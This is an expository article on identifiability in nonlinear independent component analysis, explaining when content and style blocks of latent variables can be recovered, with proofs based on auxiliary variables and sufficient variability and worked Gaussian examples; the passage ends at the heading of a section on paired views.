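# Recovering content and style as blocks of latent variables: identifiability in nonlinear ICA and deep generative models

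## What does it mean to recover content and style, and why is it hard?

Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) is a branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how to recover hidden variables from data when an unknown nonlinear function has mixed them. The standard illustration is a cocktail party where microphones record several people talking at once, and the task is to recover each voice from the recordings alone. The same problem arises with images. A photograph of a cup depends on the cup's shape, size and position and on the colour of the lamp, and a model must infer these quantities from the pixels alone.

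Many applications do not need every hidden variable on its own. A system that recognises cups needs their shape and size, in whatever form, free of the influence of the lamp. Researchers divide the hidden variables into two blocks called *content*, which stays fixed across different versions or sources of the data, and *style*, which changes. In a well-known use of this division, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) sets out to explain a popular way of training image models without labels. In this method, an encoder (a network that maps an image to a short vector of numbers) learns to give similar outputs for a photograph and its cropped or recoloured copies, which share its content but differ in style.

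Recovering a block is a less demanding goal than recovering each variable, but even unlimited samples of the data are not enough on their own to achieve it.

### The mixing function and the density of the data

Let z = (z₁, …, zₙ) stand for the *latent variables*, the unobserved quantities behind the data, and x for the data. The *mixing function* g turns one into the other:

x = g(z)

The theory assumes that g is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. Small changes in z then make small changes in x, and two different settings of z never produce the same x. An image has many more pixels than there are latent variables, so g only has to be invertible on the images it can produce, which form an n-dimensional surface in the space of all pixel patterns. This is still a strong assumption. It fails when one object in a scene completely hides another, because the hidden object's colour does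 not affect the pixels and no method can recover it.

Since z varies at random from one data point to the next, it has a probability density p(z), and the data have a density q(x) of their own. The link between the two is the *Jacobian* J(z), the matrix of partial derivatives ∂gᵢ/∂zⱼ. Column j shows how x moves when zⱼ alone moves a little. The absolute value of the determinant of J is the factor by which g stretches or shrinks a tiny volume around z. Probability that spreads over a larger volume thins out, which gives the change-of-variables formula:

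q(x) = p(z) / |det J(z)|, where z = g⁻¹(x)

Suppose two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, are independent standard Gaussians, and g maps them to x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = exp(z₁)·z₂. The rows of the Jacobian are (1, 0) and (exp(z₁)·z₂, exp(z₁)), so its determinant is exp(z₁). At z = (0, 1), the determinant is 1, the data point is x = (0, 1), and the density is about 0.097 at both z and x. At z = (1, 1), the data point is x = (1, 2.72), and g stretches the area around z by a factor of 2.72, so the density drops from 0.059 at z to 0.022 at x. Although the latent variables are independent, the observed ones are not, because x₂ spreads out more widely as x₁ grows. With enough data, an analyst can estimate q as closely as desired. The question of identifiability is whether q determines g, and with it the values of z.

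### What counts as recovery

A model is *identifiable* if the distribution of the data fixes its parameters. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines this formally as the requirement that two parameter values must be equal if they give every observation the same probability. The paper illustrates the definition with a coin. If heads comes up with probability θ, enough tosses reveal θ. Suppose instead that a computer draws a Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is at least zero. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Mean 1 with deviation 2 and mean 2 with deviation 4 both give 69% heads. Neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can tell these two pairs apart, because the model gives them the same distribution of tosses.

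The parameters of the latent-variable model are g and p, and we cannot expect the data to determine them uniquely. Suppose a learned model with mixing function ĝ matches the data density exactly. Each observation x then corresponds to two latent vectors, the true z = g⁻¹(x) and the learned ẑ = ĝ⁻¹(x), and the function h = ĝ⁻¹∘g maps z to ẑ. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf) fixes a set of acceptable maps in advance and calls the model identifiable up to that set if h always belongs to it. An identifiability theorem is therefore a statement about h, and it is stronger when the set is smaller.

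For single variables the usual target is *component-wise* identifiability. It holds if, after some reordering of the variables,

ẑ₁ = h₁(z₁), ẑ₂ = h₂(z₂), …, ẑₙ = hₙ(zₙ)

where each hᵢ is an invertible function of one variable. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, explain why nonlinear ICA cannot aim higher. If two variables are independent, then so are any functions of them taken one at a time, so independence leaves the scale of each variable open. If one latent variable is a temperature, nothing in the data distinguishes degrees Celsius from their cube. The order of the variables is a matter of labelling.

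For blocks, split the latent variables as z = (c, s), with the content c in the first k coordinates and the style s in the rest. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that a learned block ĉ *block-identifies* the content if it contains "all and only information about" c. In symbols, there must be an invertible function h from k-dimensional space to itself such that

ĉ = h(c)

This property is sometimes called subspace identifiability. The definition needs both "all" and "only", because each is trivial to satisfy without the other. An encoder that outputs a constant satisfies "only" because it carries no information, and an encoder that copies the whole image satisfies "all". Suppose the content is the shape and size of a cup, coded as two numbers, and the style is the colour of the lamp. If both coordinates of the learned block hold shape, the block has lost size, and a classifier built on it cannot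 separate an espresso cup from a mug of the same shape. If one coordinate holds shape and the other holds size plus lamp colour, the classifier will change its answer when the lamp colour changes. A block whose coordinates are shape plus size and shape minus size meets both requirements, but it fails the component-wise test because neither coordinate is a function of a single latent variable.

Both requirements can be stated using the derivatives in the Jacobian of h. "Only" means that the derivatives of ĉ with respect to s are zero everywhere. "All" means that different contents always get different codes, in which case the matrix of derivatives of ĉ with respect to c ordinarily has a non-zero determinant.

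The definition has two limits that matter later. First, ĉ can be a function of c alone and still be correlated with s. Von Kügelgen and colleagues built a set of rendered 3D scenes in which hares take on a colour close to that of their surroundings. Content and style are then dependent, so even a perfect content block that records "hare" will help to predict the animal's colour. Second, the definition places no demand on the learned style. A model may recover c as required while its style block ŝ remains a mixture of c and s.

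### Independent subspace analysis

The idea of recovering groups of variables is older than most of the nonlinear theory. In 1998 Jean-François Cardoso proposed multidimensional ICA, which assumes linear mixing, x = Az, with an unknown matrix A. The latent variables fall into groups that are independent of one another, though variables within a group may depend on each other in any way. Cardoso applied the method to electrical recordings from a pregnant woman and separated them into a two-dimensional component for the mother's heartbeat and a one-dimensional component for the foetus's.

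Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, turned this into a model of vision called independent subspace analysis. They made the density within each group depend only on the length of the vector formed by its variables. Their companion paper, *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, describes an experiment on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They reduced the patches to 160 dimensions and divided these into 40 groups of four. The four image filters learned in each group had about the same orientation and spatial frequency and nearby positions, but very different phases. The length of a group's vector therefore changes little when a pattern shifts slightly, much like the response of complex cells in the visual cortex. Because the density within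 a group is the same in all directions, any rotation of its four coordinates fits equally well, so the individual coordinates have no separate meaning and only the group as a whole is well defined.

Cardoso gave no identifiability result. Theis gave a general one in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), and it does not require knowing the group sizes in advance. A group is irreducible if no linear transformation can split off a smaller independent part. Theis proved that a random vector with finite covariance and no independent Gaussian part decomposes into irreducible independent groups, and that this decomposition is unique up to the order of the groups and an invertible linear map within each. This is the linear form of block-identifiability, ĉ = Lc, where L is an invertible matrix.

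Theis also tested three standard ICA algorithms, which look for single variables, on data that mixed one two-dimensional group with one single variable. The algorithms ran 100 times, and no run recovered the original mixing matrix, but two of the algorithms found the correct groups.

The modern problem differs from this one in two ways. First, the linear map L becomes a nonlinear function h, which can be any smooth invertible function. Second, much of the work allows content and style to depend on each other, which independent subspace analysis rules out. For example, von Kügelgen and colleagues let content influence style.

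### Two meanings of invariant content

"Content stays fixed" has two readings in the literature, and they support different conclusions.

In the first, the data come as *paired views*, two observations x and x̃ made from the same content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues model an image and its augmented copy in this way. The same g produces both, from z = (c, s) and z̃ = (c̃, s̃), and the model requires

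c̃ = c in every pair

while some or all of the style variables may change. What stays fixed is the *value* of the content.

In the second reading the data come from *unpaired domains*, for example a folder of photographs and a folder of sketches, with no sketch that corresponds to any particular photograph. An observed label u says which folder an item came from. The assumption is now

p(c | u) = p(c) for every domain u

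while p(s | u) changes from one domain to the next. Both folders hold the same proportions of cats and dogs, say. What stays fixed is the *distribution* of the content, and the assumption says nothing about any individual item.

If learned content has the same value for the photograph and the sketch in every matched pair, it also has the same distribution across photographs and sketches, but the converse is false. Suppose content c is a single number whose distribution is symmetric around zero, and a learned model outputs c for photographs and −c for sketches. The two distributions of learned content are identical, so a check on distributions would miss that the sign is flipped for every sketch. One matched pair with content 2 would reveal the error, because the model outputs 2 for the photograph and −2 for the sketch.

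A sign flip that applies on only one side of the border between two folders may seem contrived. We first show how little a single unlabelled data set determines, then give a smooth version of the flip.

### The impossibility result

If the mixing is linear, x = Az, and the latent variables are independent with at most one of them Gaussian, the data determine A up to the order and scale of the variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the intuition that a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the least Gaussian combinations of the data are the original variables. The Gaussian case is an exception because, as Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, a vector of independent standard Gaussians keeps its distribution under every rotation, so rotated latent variables explain the data equally well.

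The guarantee does not hold for nonlinear mixing, whether or not the sources are Gaussian. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if g can be any smooth invertible function, the problem always has infinitely many solutions that are not simple relabellings of one another. Their argument builds on a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s, which turns any data vector with a density into independent variables, one coordinate at a time.

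With two observed variables, the first step replaces x₁ by its rank in the population:

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)

A tenth of all data points have y₁ below 0.1, half have y₁ below 0.5, and so on, which makes y₁ uniform between 0 and 1. The second step ranks x₂ only among the data points that share the same x₁:

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Within each such group the ranks are again uniform, whatever the value of x₁, so y₂ is independent of x₁ and therefore of y₁. The change-of-variables formula confirms this. The derivative of y₁ with respect to x₁ is the density of x₁, and the derivative of y₂ with respect to x₂ is the conditional density of x₂ given x₁. Because y₁ does not depend on x₂, the determinant of the Jacobian is the product of these two densities, which is q(x). Dividing q(x) by this determinant gives a density of 1 over the unit square. With more variables, each new coordinate is a point's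 rank among the points that agree with it on all earlier variables, much as Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation makes each vector orthogonal to the earlier ones in turn.

In the earlier example, x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = exp(z₁)·z₂. If the construction starts from x₁, it returns the rank of z₁ and the rank of z₂, which is the right answer, but only because x₁ happens to contain a single latent variable. If it starts from x₂, the first output is the rank of exp(z₁)·z₂, which mixes both latent variables. For instance, the latent settings (0, 1) and (0.69, 0.5) both give x₂ = 1 and therefore the same first output. The second output is the rank of x₁ among points with that x₂. This new pair is exactly as independent and uniform as the first, and an invertible function connects it to the data, so q gives no basis for choosing between the two pairs.

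An analyst could also start the construction from an arbitrary smooth function of x₁ and x₂ instead of either variable, as long as a second coordinate can complete it to an invertible transformation. The construction then produces a second variable that is independent of the first. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could be an independent component. Assumptions about the shape of the latent distributions do not help either. Once the outputs are uniform, a further function of each coordinate can give it the same distribution as the true latent variable, so the false solution can satisfy those assumptions too.

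Gresele and colleagues point out that the construction yields independent outputs even when the true latent variables are dependent. Independence among a model's learned variables is therefore no evidence that the model has recovered the true ones. They also note that no fixed prior distribution over the latent variables, whether or not it makes them independent, is enough to identify them from independent samples. The same problem applies to blocks of variables. If the construction's first output can be any suitable function of the data, it can be a mixture of content and style instead of the content alone.

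In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues restated the result for *disentanglement*, which in machine learning means learning representations in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation. They proved that, for any latent density in which two or more variables are independent, infinitely many invertible maps of the latent space leave the density unchanged while making every output depend on every input. A learner with only unlabelled data therefore cannot tell the factors from such an entangled version of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the argument a slight variation on Darmois's. They also point out that variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two widely used families of generative model, commonly assume Gaussian latent variables and so have the old rotation problem as well.

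One family of maps of this kind, which Gresele and colleagues call the rotated-Gaussian map, is easy to write down. The map first applies a separate function to each latent variable to make it standard Gaussian. It then rotates the resulting vector, which mixes the variables but leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and finally returns each coordinate to its original distribution. The rotation angle can be fixed at any value or depend on another quantity.

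### A rotation that style controls

Let content be a point c = (c₁, c₂) in the plane with a standard Gaussian distribution, the same in every domain. Let style be a single number s, independent of c within each domain, whose distribution may differ between domains in any way. Write R(θ) for the rotation of the plane by the angle θ, and choose a constant a other than zero. Now consider a learned model that reads the latent variables as

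ĉ = R(as)·c and ŝ = s

It outputs the correct style but rotates the content by an angle proportional to the style. Its mixing function first undoes the rotation and then applies the true g, so that ĝ(ĉ, ŝ) = g(R(−aŝ)·ĉ, ŝ). This function is smooth and invertible, as the theory requires, and it reproduces every data point.

The distribution of the latent variables is also unchanged. Fix a value of s. The angle is then a constant, and a standard Gaussian in the plane stays standard Gaussian when it turns by a constant angle. So ĉ has the same distribution for every value of s, which means that ĉ is independent of ŝ and standard Gaussian, just as c was. The formula gives the same answer. The Jacobian of the map from (c, s) to (ĉ, ŝ) has R(as) in its upper left corner, zeros below it and a 1 in the lower right corner, so its determinant is 1 and no volume changes. The density of the learned variables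 in domain u is

p(R(−aŝ)·ĉ) · p(ŝ | u) = p(ĉ) · p(ŝ | u)

because the Gaussian density p depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation preserves. This holds in every domain at once, however many there are and however differently style behaves in them. The false model meets the requirement that content have the same distribution everywhere, and it fits the data exactly as well as the truth.

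With a = π/2, one unit of style turns the content by a quarter circle:

| Style s | Angle | How the model reads true content (1, 0) | True content that the model reads as (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| 1 | 90° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 2 | 180° | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The model encodes the content (1, 0) as (1, 0) when s = 0 and as (0, 1) when s = 1, so the learned block fails the "only" requirement. It also fails the "all" requirement, because a learned value of (1, 0) can come from any point on the unit circle, depending on the style, and ĉ alone does not determine which. Rotation preserves the distance of c from the origin, so ĉ still determines that distance, but not the direction of c. If direction encoded a dog's breed and s the darkness of the picture, the model would assign dogs to the wrong breed as pictures got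 darker, while the proportions of the breeds stayed correct in every domain.

The example needs at least two content dimensions. On a line, with ŝ = s, the only smooth invertible maps that preserve a Gaussian at each value of s are c itself and −c, and a model cannot change smoothly from one to the other as s varies. In the plane, rotation connects a vector to its opposite continuously, so the map can vary smoothly with s. The example does not require Gaussian content. If the content variables are independent with some other smooth distribution, the rotated-Gaussian map, with the angle again set by s, also mixes style into the recovered content while preserving its distribution.

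### Information that can help

Something must therefore enter the problem besides the distribution of x. The literature has tried three main sources.

Paired views are one way to rule out this rotation. Suppose two views share the content c = (1, 0) but have styles 0 and 1. The rotation gives them the learned contents (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a learner that requires equal content within each pair rejects it. The general proof must show that every other leak of style into content also violates this requirement.

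Another is an *auxiliary variable*, an observed quantity u on which the latent distribution depends. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) lists class labels, domain indices and time indices as typical cases and describes them as a form of weak supervision. The latent variables must now be independent within each value of u, so a false solution must satisfy the constraints for every value of u. In the example above, the rotation still satisfies them all, because the distribution of content does not depend on u.

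The last is a restriction on g. Buchholz and colleagues prove, for instance, that single variables can be recovered under mild conditions on their distributions if g preserves angles locally. If the true g has this property, the rotated model's mixing function does not, because it shears the latent space by an amount that grows with the distance of c from the origin.

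## How do conditional independence and sufficient variability make recovery possible?

An auxiliary variable u, such as a domain label or a time index, divides the data into groups that share one mixing function but differ in their latent distributions. The analyst can estimate a density q(x | u) for each group and compare the densities. At any x, the mixing function stretches or shrinks volume by the same factor in every group, so this factor cancels in the ratio of two groups' densities, leaving only the ratio of their latent densities. Most identifiability proofs with auxiliary variables start from this cancellation.

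### From time segments to auxiliary variables

According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Sprekeler and colleagues probably gave the first identifiability proof for nonlinear ICA with general mixing functions in 2014. The proof applies to time series and relies on autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles its own past. Its drawback is that every hidden signal must have a different autocorrelation.

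Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, relied instead on distributions that change over time. Their method cuts a time series into segments, labels each data point with the number of its segment, and trains a neural network to guess the label. If the segments are equally long and the classifier is perfect, then

w_τ · φ(x) + b_τ = log q(x | τ) − log q(x | 1)

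where φ(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and w_τ and b_τ are the classifier's weights for segment τ. Suppose that each latent variable changes across segments only through the weight that its log density puts on a single function T. For a Gaussian with mean zero and a changing variance, T(z) is z². The right-hand side is then a weighted sum of T(z₁), …, T(zₙ) plus a constant. If the weights vary independently enough across segments, φ(x) must equal these n functions up to an invertible linear map and a shift, and ordinary linear ICA can undo the linear map. Hyvärinen and Morioka also allowed some latent variables to keep the same distribution throughout, in which case the method recovers only the ones that change.

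Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replaced the segment number with any observed u that makes the latent variables conditionally independent:

log p(z | u) = log p(z₁ | u) + … + log p(zₙ | u)

The auxiliary variable u could be a class label, the previous data point in a series, the position of a patch within an image, or a soundtrack that accompanies a picture. A classifier learns to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u comes from another data point chosen at random. The theory no longer requires the single function T, and the latent distributions can have almost any smooth form.

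Latent variables can be independent given u even if they are correlated overall. If photographs have higher brightness and higher contrast than scans, brightness and contrast are correlated in the pooled data but may be independent within each group. The condition excludes some choices of u, such as the observed variable x₁ = z₁ + z₂. Given u = x₁, z₁ equals u − z₂, so each latent variable determines the other. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner remark that if a u computed from x were enough for recovery, it would contradict Darmois's impossibility result. The auxiliary variable therefore has to contain information that x lacks.

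Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, carried the theory over to variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE consists of a decoder, which turns latent variables into data, and an encoder, which works in the other direction. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. An ordinary VAE gives the latent variables one fixed distribution. The identifiable version, iVAE, gives them a distribution p(z | u) that depends on u, and it allows noise, so that x = g(z) + ε. Each latent variable follows an exponential family with k functions:

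log p(zᵢ | u) = λᵢ₁(u)·Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)·Tᵢₖ(zᵢ) + terms in zᵢ alone or in u alone

For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the functions are z and z². The main theorem requires nk + 1 values of u. Subtracting the weights λ at one of these, the reference value, from the weights at the others must give an invertible matrix. The learned functions T then match the true ones up to an invertible linear map. If k is at least 2, mild smoothness conditions prevent this map from mixing different latent variables, so recovery is component-wise. The same holds for k = 1 if T both rises and falls, as z² does.

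In a test with five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, iVAE reached a mean correlation above 0.95 between true and learned variables, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. The experiments also showed a weakness of time-contrastive learning. When one observed variable had a very different mean in each segment, the classifier could identify the segment from that variable alone, so it reached high accuracy without separating the latent variables. Its outputs equal the log density ratios only if its predicted probabilities are exactly right, which high accuracy does not guarantee. Khemakhem and colleagues originally extended their theorem to discrete data, but later found an error in the proof and withdrew that part.

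### The Jacobian cancels

Suppose a learned model matches the true density q(x | u) for every value of u, and let v be the function that maps the learned latent vector ẑ to the true z, the inverse of the map h defined earlier. The change-of-variables formula holds in both models:

log q(x | u) = log p(z | u) − log |det J_g(z)|

log q(x | u) = log p̂(ẑ | u) − log |det J_ĝ(ẑ)|

The determinants depend on x but not on u. Choose a reference value u₀ and subtract from each line the same line with u₀ in place of u. The determinants cancel, and since the left-hand sides are equal, so are the right-hand sides:

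log p̂(ẑ | u) − log p̂(ẑ | u₀) = log p(z | u) − log p(z | u₀)

If an image's density is three times as high among sketches as among photographs, then the density of its latent vector must be too, in the true model and in every learned model that fits the data.

Conditional independence turns each log density into a sum. Write dᵢ(zᵢ, u) for log p(zᵢ | u) − log p(zᵢ | u₀), which measures how much more common the value zᵢ is under u than under u₀. Then

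d̂₁(ẑ₁, u) + … + d̂ₙ(ẑₙ, u) = d₁(z₁, u) + … + dₙ(zₙ, u)

Each term on the left contains one learned variable, but each zᵢ on the right may depend on all of them through v. The rest of the proof shows that, if the distributions vary enough with u, the two sides can be equal only when v has a simple form.

### Two derivatives recover single variables

Differentiate this equation with respect to two different learned variables, ẑⱼ and ẑₖ. Every term on the left vanishes, because none contains both. The chain rule gives the right-hand side:

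0 = Σᵢ [ dᵢ″(zᵢ, u) · (∂zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑₖ) + dᵢ′(zᵢ, u) · ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ∂ẑₖ ]

The primes stand for derivatives with respect to zᵢ. At a fixed point, the products of first derivatives and the mixed second derivatives are 2n unknown numbers. These numbers depend on v but not on u, while the coefficients dᵢ′ and dᵢ″ change with u. Each value of u therefore gives one linear equation in the same unknowns, with zero on the other side. If 2n of these equations have linearly independent coefficients, all the unknowns must be zero.

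*Sufficient variability* requires that such values of u exist at every point z. This takes 2n + 1 values, counting the reference u₀. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner call it their only assumption that is not weak or natural.

Once the products are zero, at most one learned variable can affect each zᵢ at any given point, and at least one must because v is invertible. It must be the same variable everywhere, because switching to another would require a point where all the derivatives of zᵢ are zero, and the Jacobian of v would be singular there. Each true variable is therefore an invertible function of a single learned variable, which is component-wise recovery.

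Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, adapted this argument to data with a content block. If a content variable has the same distribution in every domain, its dᵢ is zero and it drops out of the equations. Only the 2n_s unknowns of the n_s style variables remain, so 2n_s + 1 domains are enough. The conclusion also covers only the style variables. Each true style variable depends on one learned variable, which must be a style variable because a function of a single learned content variable would have the same distribution in every domain.

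### One derivative recovers the style block

If the goal is only to recover style as a block, one derivative is enough. Write z = (c, s) and differentiate the equation for the d terms once, with respect to a learned content variable ĉⱼ. The learned model gives its content the same distribution in every domain, so the left-hand side depends only on ŝ and its derivative is zero. On the right, the terms for true content are zero as well. This leaves

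0 = d₁′(s₁, u)·∂s₁/∂ĉⱼ + … + d_{n_s}′(s_{n_s}, u)·∂s_{n_s}/∂ĉⱼ

A *score* is the derivative of a log density with respect to its variable, so each dᵢ′ is the difference between two domains' scores. There are now n_s unknowns, and they are all zero if the score differences between n_s other domains and the reference domain are linearly independent at every s. Changing the learned content while holding the learned style fixed then does not change the true style, so s is a function of ŝ alone.

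The Jacobian of v shows that the reverse is also true. Its blocks have this pattern:

| Derivatives of | with respect to ŝ | with respect to ĉ |
|---|---|---|
| true style s | invertible | zero |
| true content c | unrestricted | invertible |

The inverse of such a matrix has its zero block in the same place, so ∂ŝ/∂c = 0 and the learned style depends only on the true style. The learned style therefore contains all and only the information in s, as block-identifiability requires.

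This last step requires the learned style block to be the right size. A model with too few style coordinates cannot fit the data, because s would have to be a function of fewer than n_s numbers. A model with too many can fit the data, but the extra coordinates may encode content, so Kong and colleagues keep the changing part of the latent space as small as possible.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, proved the block result in this form. Their paper gives two different domain counts. The formal theorem asks for n_s + 1 values of u, while the introduction and the discussion after the theorem speak of n + 1, where n counts all latent variables. The proof supports n_s + 1. It solves for n_s unknowns, and vectors with n_s entries cannot supply more than n_s linearly independent differences. For an image model with 20 latent variables,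 three of them style, the requirements compare as follows:

| What the theorem recovers | Values of u | With n = 20 and n_s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every latent variable, when all of them change | 2n + 1 | 41 |
| Each style variable separately | 2n_s + 1 | 7 |
| Style as a block | n_s + 1 | 4 |

The block result is weaker than component-wise recovery, as the Gaussian example below shows, although Li and colleagues describe it as an equivalent result that requires fewer domains. They also prove a version in which u combines domain and class label, so a few domains with several classes each can supply many values of u.

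### Dependence within and between the blocks

The block argument uses less than full conditional independence. It needs only that the density ratio between any two domains depends on style alone:

log p(c, s | u) − log p(c, s | u₀) = r_u(s)

The learned model must have the same property, with some function r̂_u(ŝ). Since both models must assign the same ratio to each observation, r̂_u(ŝ) = r_u(s). Differentiating with respect to ĉⱼ gives

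0 = Σᵢ (∂r_u/∂sᵢ) · (∂sᵢ/∂ĉⱼ)

and n_s linearly independent gradients of r_u again make every ∂sᵢ/∂ĉⱼ zero. The style variables may depend on one another in any way, and so may the content variables.

Content and style can also be somewhat dependent. The ratio depends on s alone exactly when p(c | s, u) is the same for every u. In wildlife camera photographs, for example, the style s could be habitat and c could be species. One region may have more forest and another more grassland, but if each habitat supports the same mix of species in both regions, the ratio depends only on habitat. The overall species frequencies then differ between regions, so species is not content in the strict sense of having a fixed distribution, but the argument still recovers the habitat block.

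Influence in the other direction usually breaks the condition. Suppose the domains are winter and summer, species is the content and colour is the style. Hares turn white in winter, while crows stay black all year. White therefore becomes more common in winter among hares but not among crows, so the density ratio depends on content as well as style.

Each log-ratio r_u equals log q(x | u) − log q(x | u₀), so an analyst can estimate it from data without knowing g. If n_s of these log-ratios have linearly independent gradients, their values together determine the style, at least within a small neighbourhood of each point. A perfect domain classifier therefore encodes style in its log-odds, just as time-contrastive learning encodes the changing sources in its hidden layer.

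Without conditional independence, theorems about the whole latent space usually need more domains. In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) allow the latent variables to influence one another and recover the block most directly related to a class label. Their condition requires 2n + 1 values of u, plus one for every pair of latent variables that stay dependent given all the others, because each such pair adds an unknown to the second-derivative equations. The requirement can grow much faster, even when the mixing is linear. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) studies dependent latent variables that each domain rescales. Its variability condition requires (n + 3 choose 4) domains, which is 15 for three latent variables and 8,855 for twenty.

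### An example with three Gaussian domains

Let style consist of two variables, s₁ and s₂, which are independent Gaussians with variance 1 in every domain. Their means are (0, 0) in domain A, (1, 0) in domain B and (0, 1) in domain C. Content has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of style.

The score of a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean μ is −(s − μ). Subtracting domain A's score from another domain's leaves the other domain's mean, so the score differences are (1, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C. These differences are linearly independent at every s, and the three domains meet the requirement of n_s + 1. Any learned model that fits the data and keeps its content distribution fixed across domains must therefore recover the style block.

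It need not recover s₁ and s₂ separately. Suppose the model rotates the style plane by 45 degrees:

| Domain | True mean of style | Mean after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| C | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The rotated variables still have variance 1 and are independent within each domain. Every point stays the same distance from every mean, so its density doesn't change. For example, the style (1, 0) has density 0.159 in domain B and 0.059 in domain C. The rotation moves it to (0.71, 0.71), which has the same two densities under the rotated model. We therefore cannot tell the two models apart from the data, even though each learned variable mixes s₁ and s₂.

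The log density ratios do not identify the latent variables here, even though they equal s₁ − ½ for domain B and s₂ − ½ for domain C. An analyst who estimated them would have both true variables up to a constant, but could not know it. The ratios show the directions in which the domain means move, which in this example happen to coincide with the latent variables. If the true variables were the rotated ones, the ratios would be the same functions of x.

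Adding more domains that differ only in their means does not help. The variances never change, so every dᵢ″ is zero and half the coefficients in the second-derivative equations are missing. Khemakhem and colleagues use the same rotations to prove this limit for Gaussians in which only the mean changes. *TRACE* (2026), which studies latent variables that evolve over time, also lists Gaussian noise with constant variance as a case where sufficient variability fails.

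A change in variance can rule out the rotation. If s₁ has variance 4 in domain B, the two rotated variables have a covariance of 1.5 there, so they are no longer conditionally independent. When means and variances both vary freely across five domains (2n_s + 1 with n_s = 2), the second-derivative equations generally have full rank. Gaussians with changing mean and variance meet the criterion of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, although they remark in passing that this family is too simple for their theorem. The criterion requires that the pairs of first and second derivatives of the functions T not be proportional. For z and z² these pairs are (1, 0) and (2z, 2), which are never proportional. *Identifiable Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders for Nonlinear and Nonstationary Spatio-Temporal Blind Source Separation* (2025) also includes this family among those that allow component-wise recovery.

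Gaussians with a fixed mean and a changing variance show that the 2n + 1 condition is sufficient but not necessary. They have only one function, z², so the first and second derivatives always change in proportion and the condition fails. The iVAE theorem for k = 1 shows that the variables can still be recovered separately.

Extra knowledge about the domains can also separate the variables. If the analyst knows that only one style variable changes between A and B, then n_s is 1 for that pair, and recovering the style block recovers the variable itself. This knowledge rules out the rotated model, in which both means change between A and B. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) points out that two domains that differ in one variable identify that variable, but pooling them with a third domain in which another variable changes reduces the guarantee to the two-variable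 block. Learning from the domains in sequence can preserve the identification of the first variable. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) instead uses a sparse mixing function to recover blocks, and changes in distribution to separate the variables.

Having enough domains does not by itself guarantee recovery. If the three means are instead (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the score differences are (1, 1) and (2, 2), which are linearly dependent. The distribution of s₁ + s₂ then changes across domains, but that of s₁ − s₂ does not. Suppose content is a single standard Gaussian variable c. A model can then use (s₁ − s₂)/√2 as its content and place c in its style block with (s₁ + s₂)/√2. This model fits perfectly because all three variables are independent with variance 1 and the learned content has mean zero in every domain.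 If s₁ is brightness, s₂ is contrast and c is the size of a cup, the learned content represents the difference between brightness and contrast and contains no information about the cup.

Domains that nearly line up cause a milder problem, because they make recovery sensitive to estimation errors. With means (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the theorem applies, but solving for the second unknown requires dividing by 0.01, which can magnify errors in the estimated scores a hundredfold. The theorems assume exact densities and do not establish how much data a given set of domains requires.

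### Why the learned content can still contain style

The derivation guarantees recovery of the style variables, whose distributions change, but gives no such guarantee for the learned content. In the matrix of derivatives, the block for true content with respect to learned style is unrestricted. After inverting the matrix, the corresponding block, ∂ĉ/∂s, is also unrestricted, so learned content can depend on true style.

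This freedom allows the rotation controlled by style, ĉ = R(as)·c with ŝ = s. The rotation leaves the style and every density ratio unchanged, so it satisfies every equation above for any number of domains. Kong et al. and Li et al. therefore add a separate assumption for content, called domain variability, about the probabilities of whole sets of latent values.

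## Why do paired views isolate the content they share?

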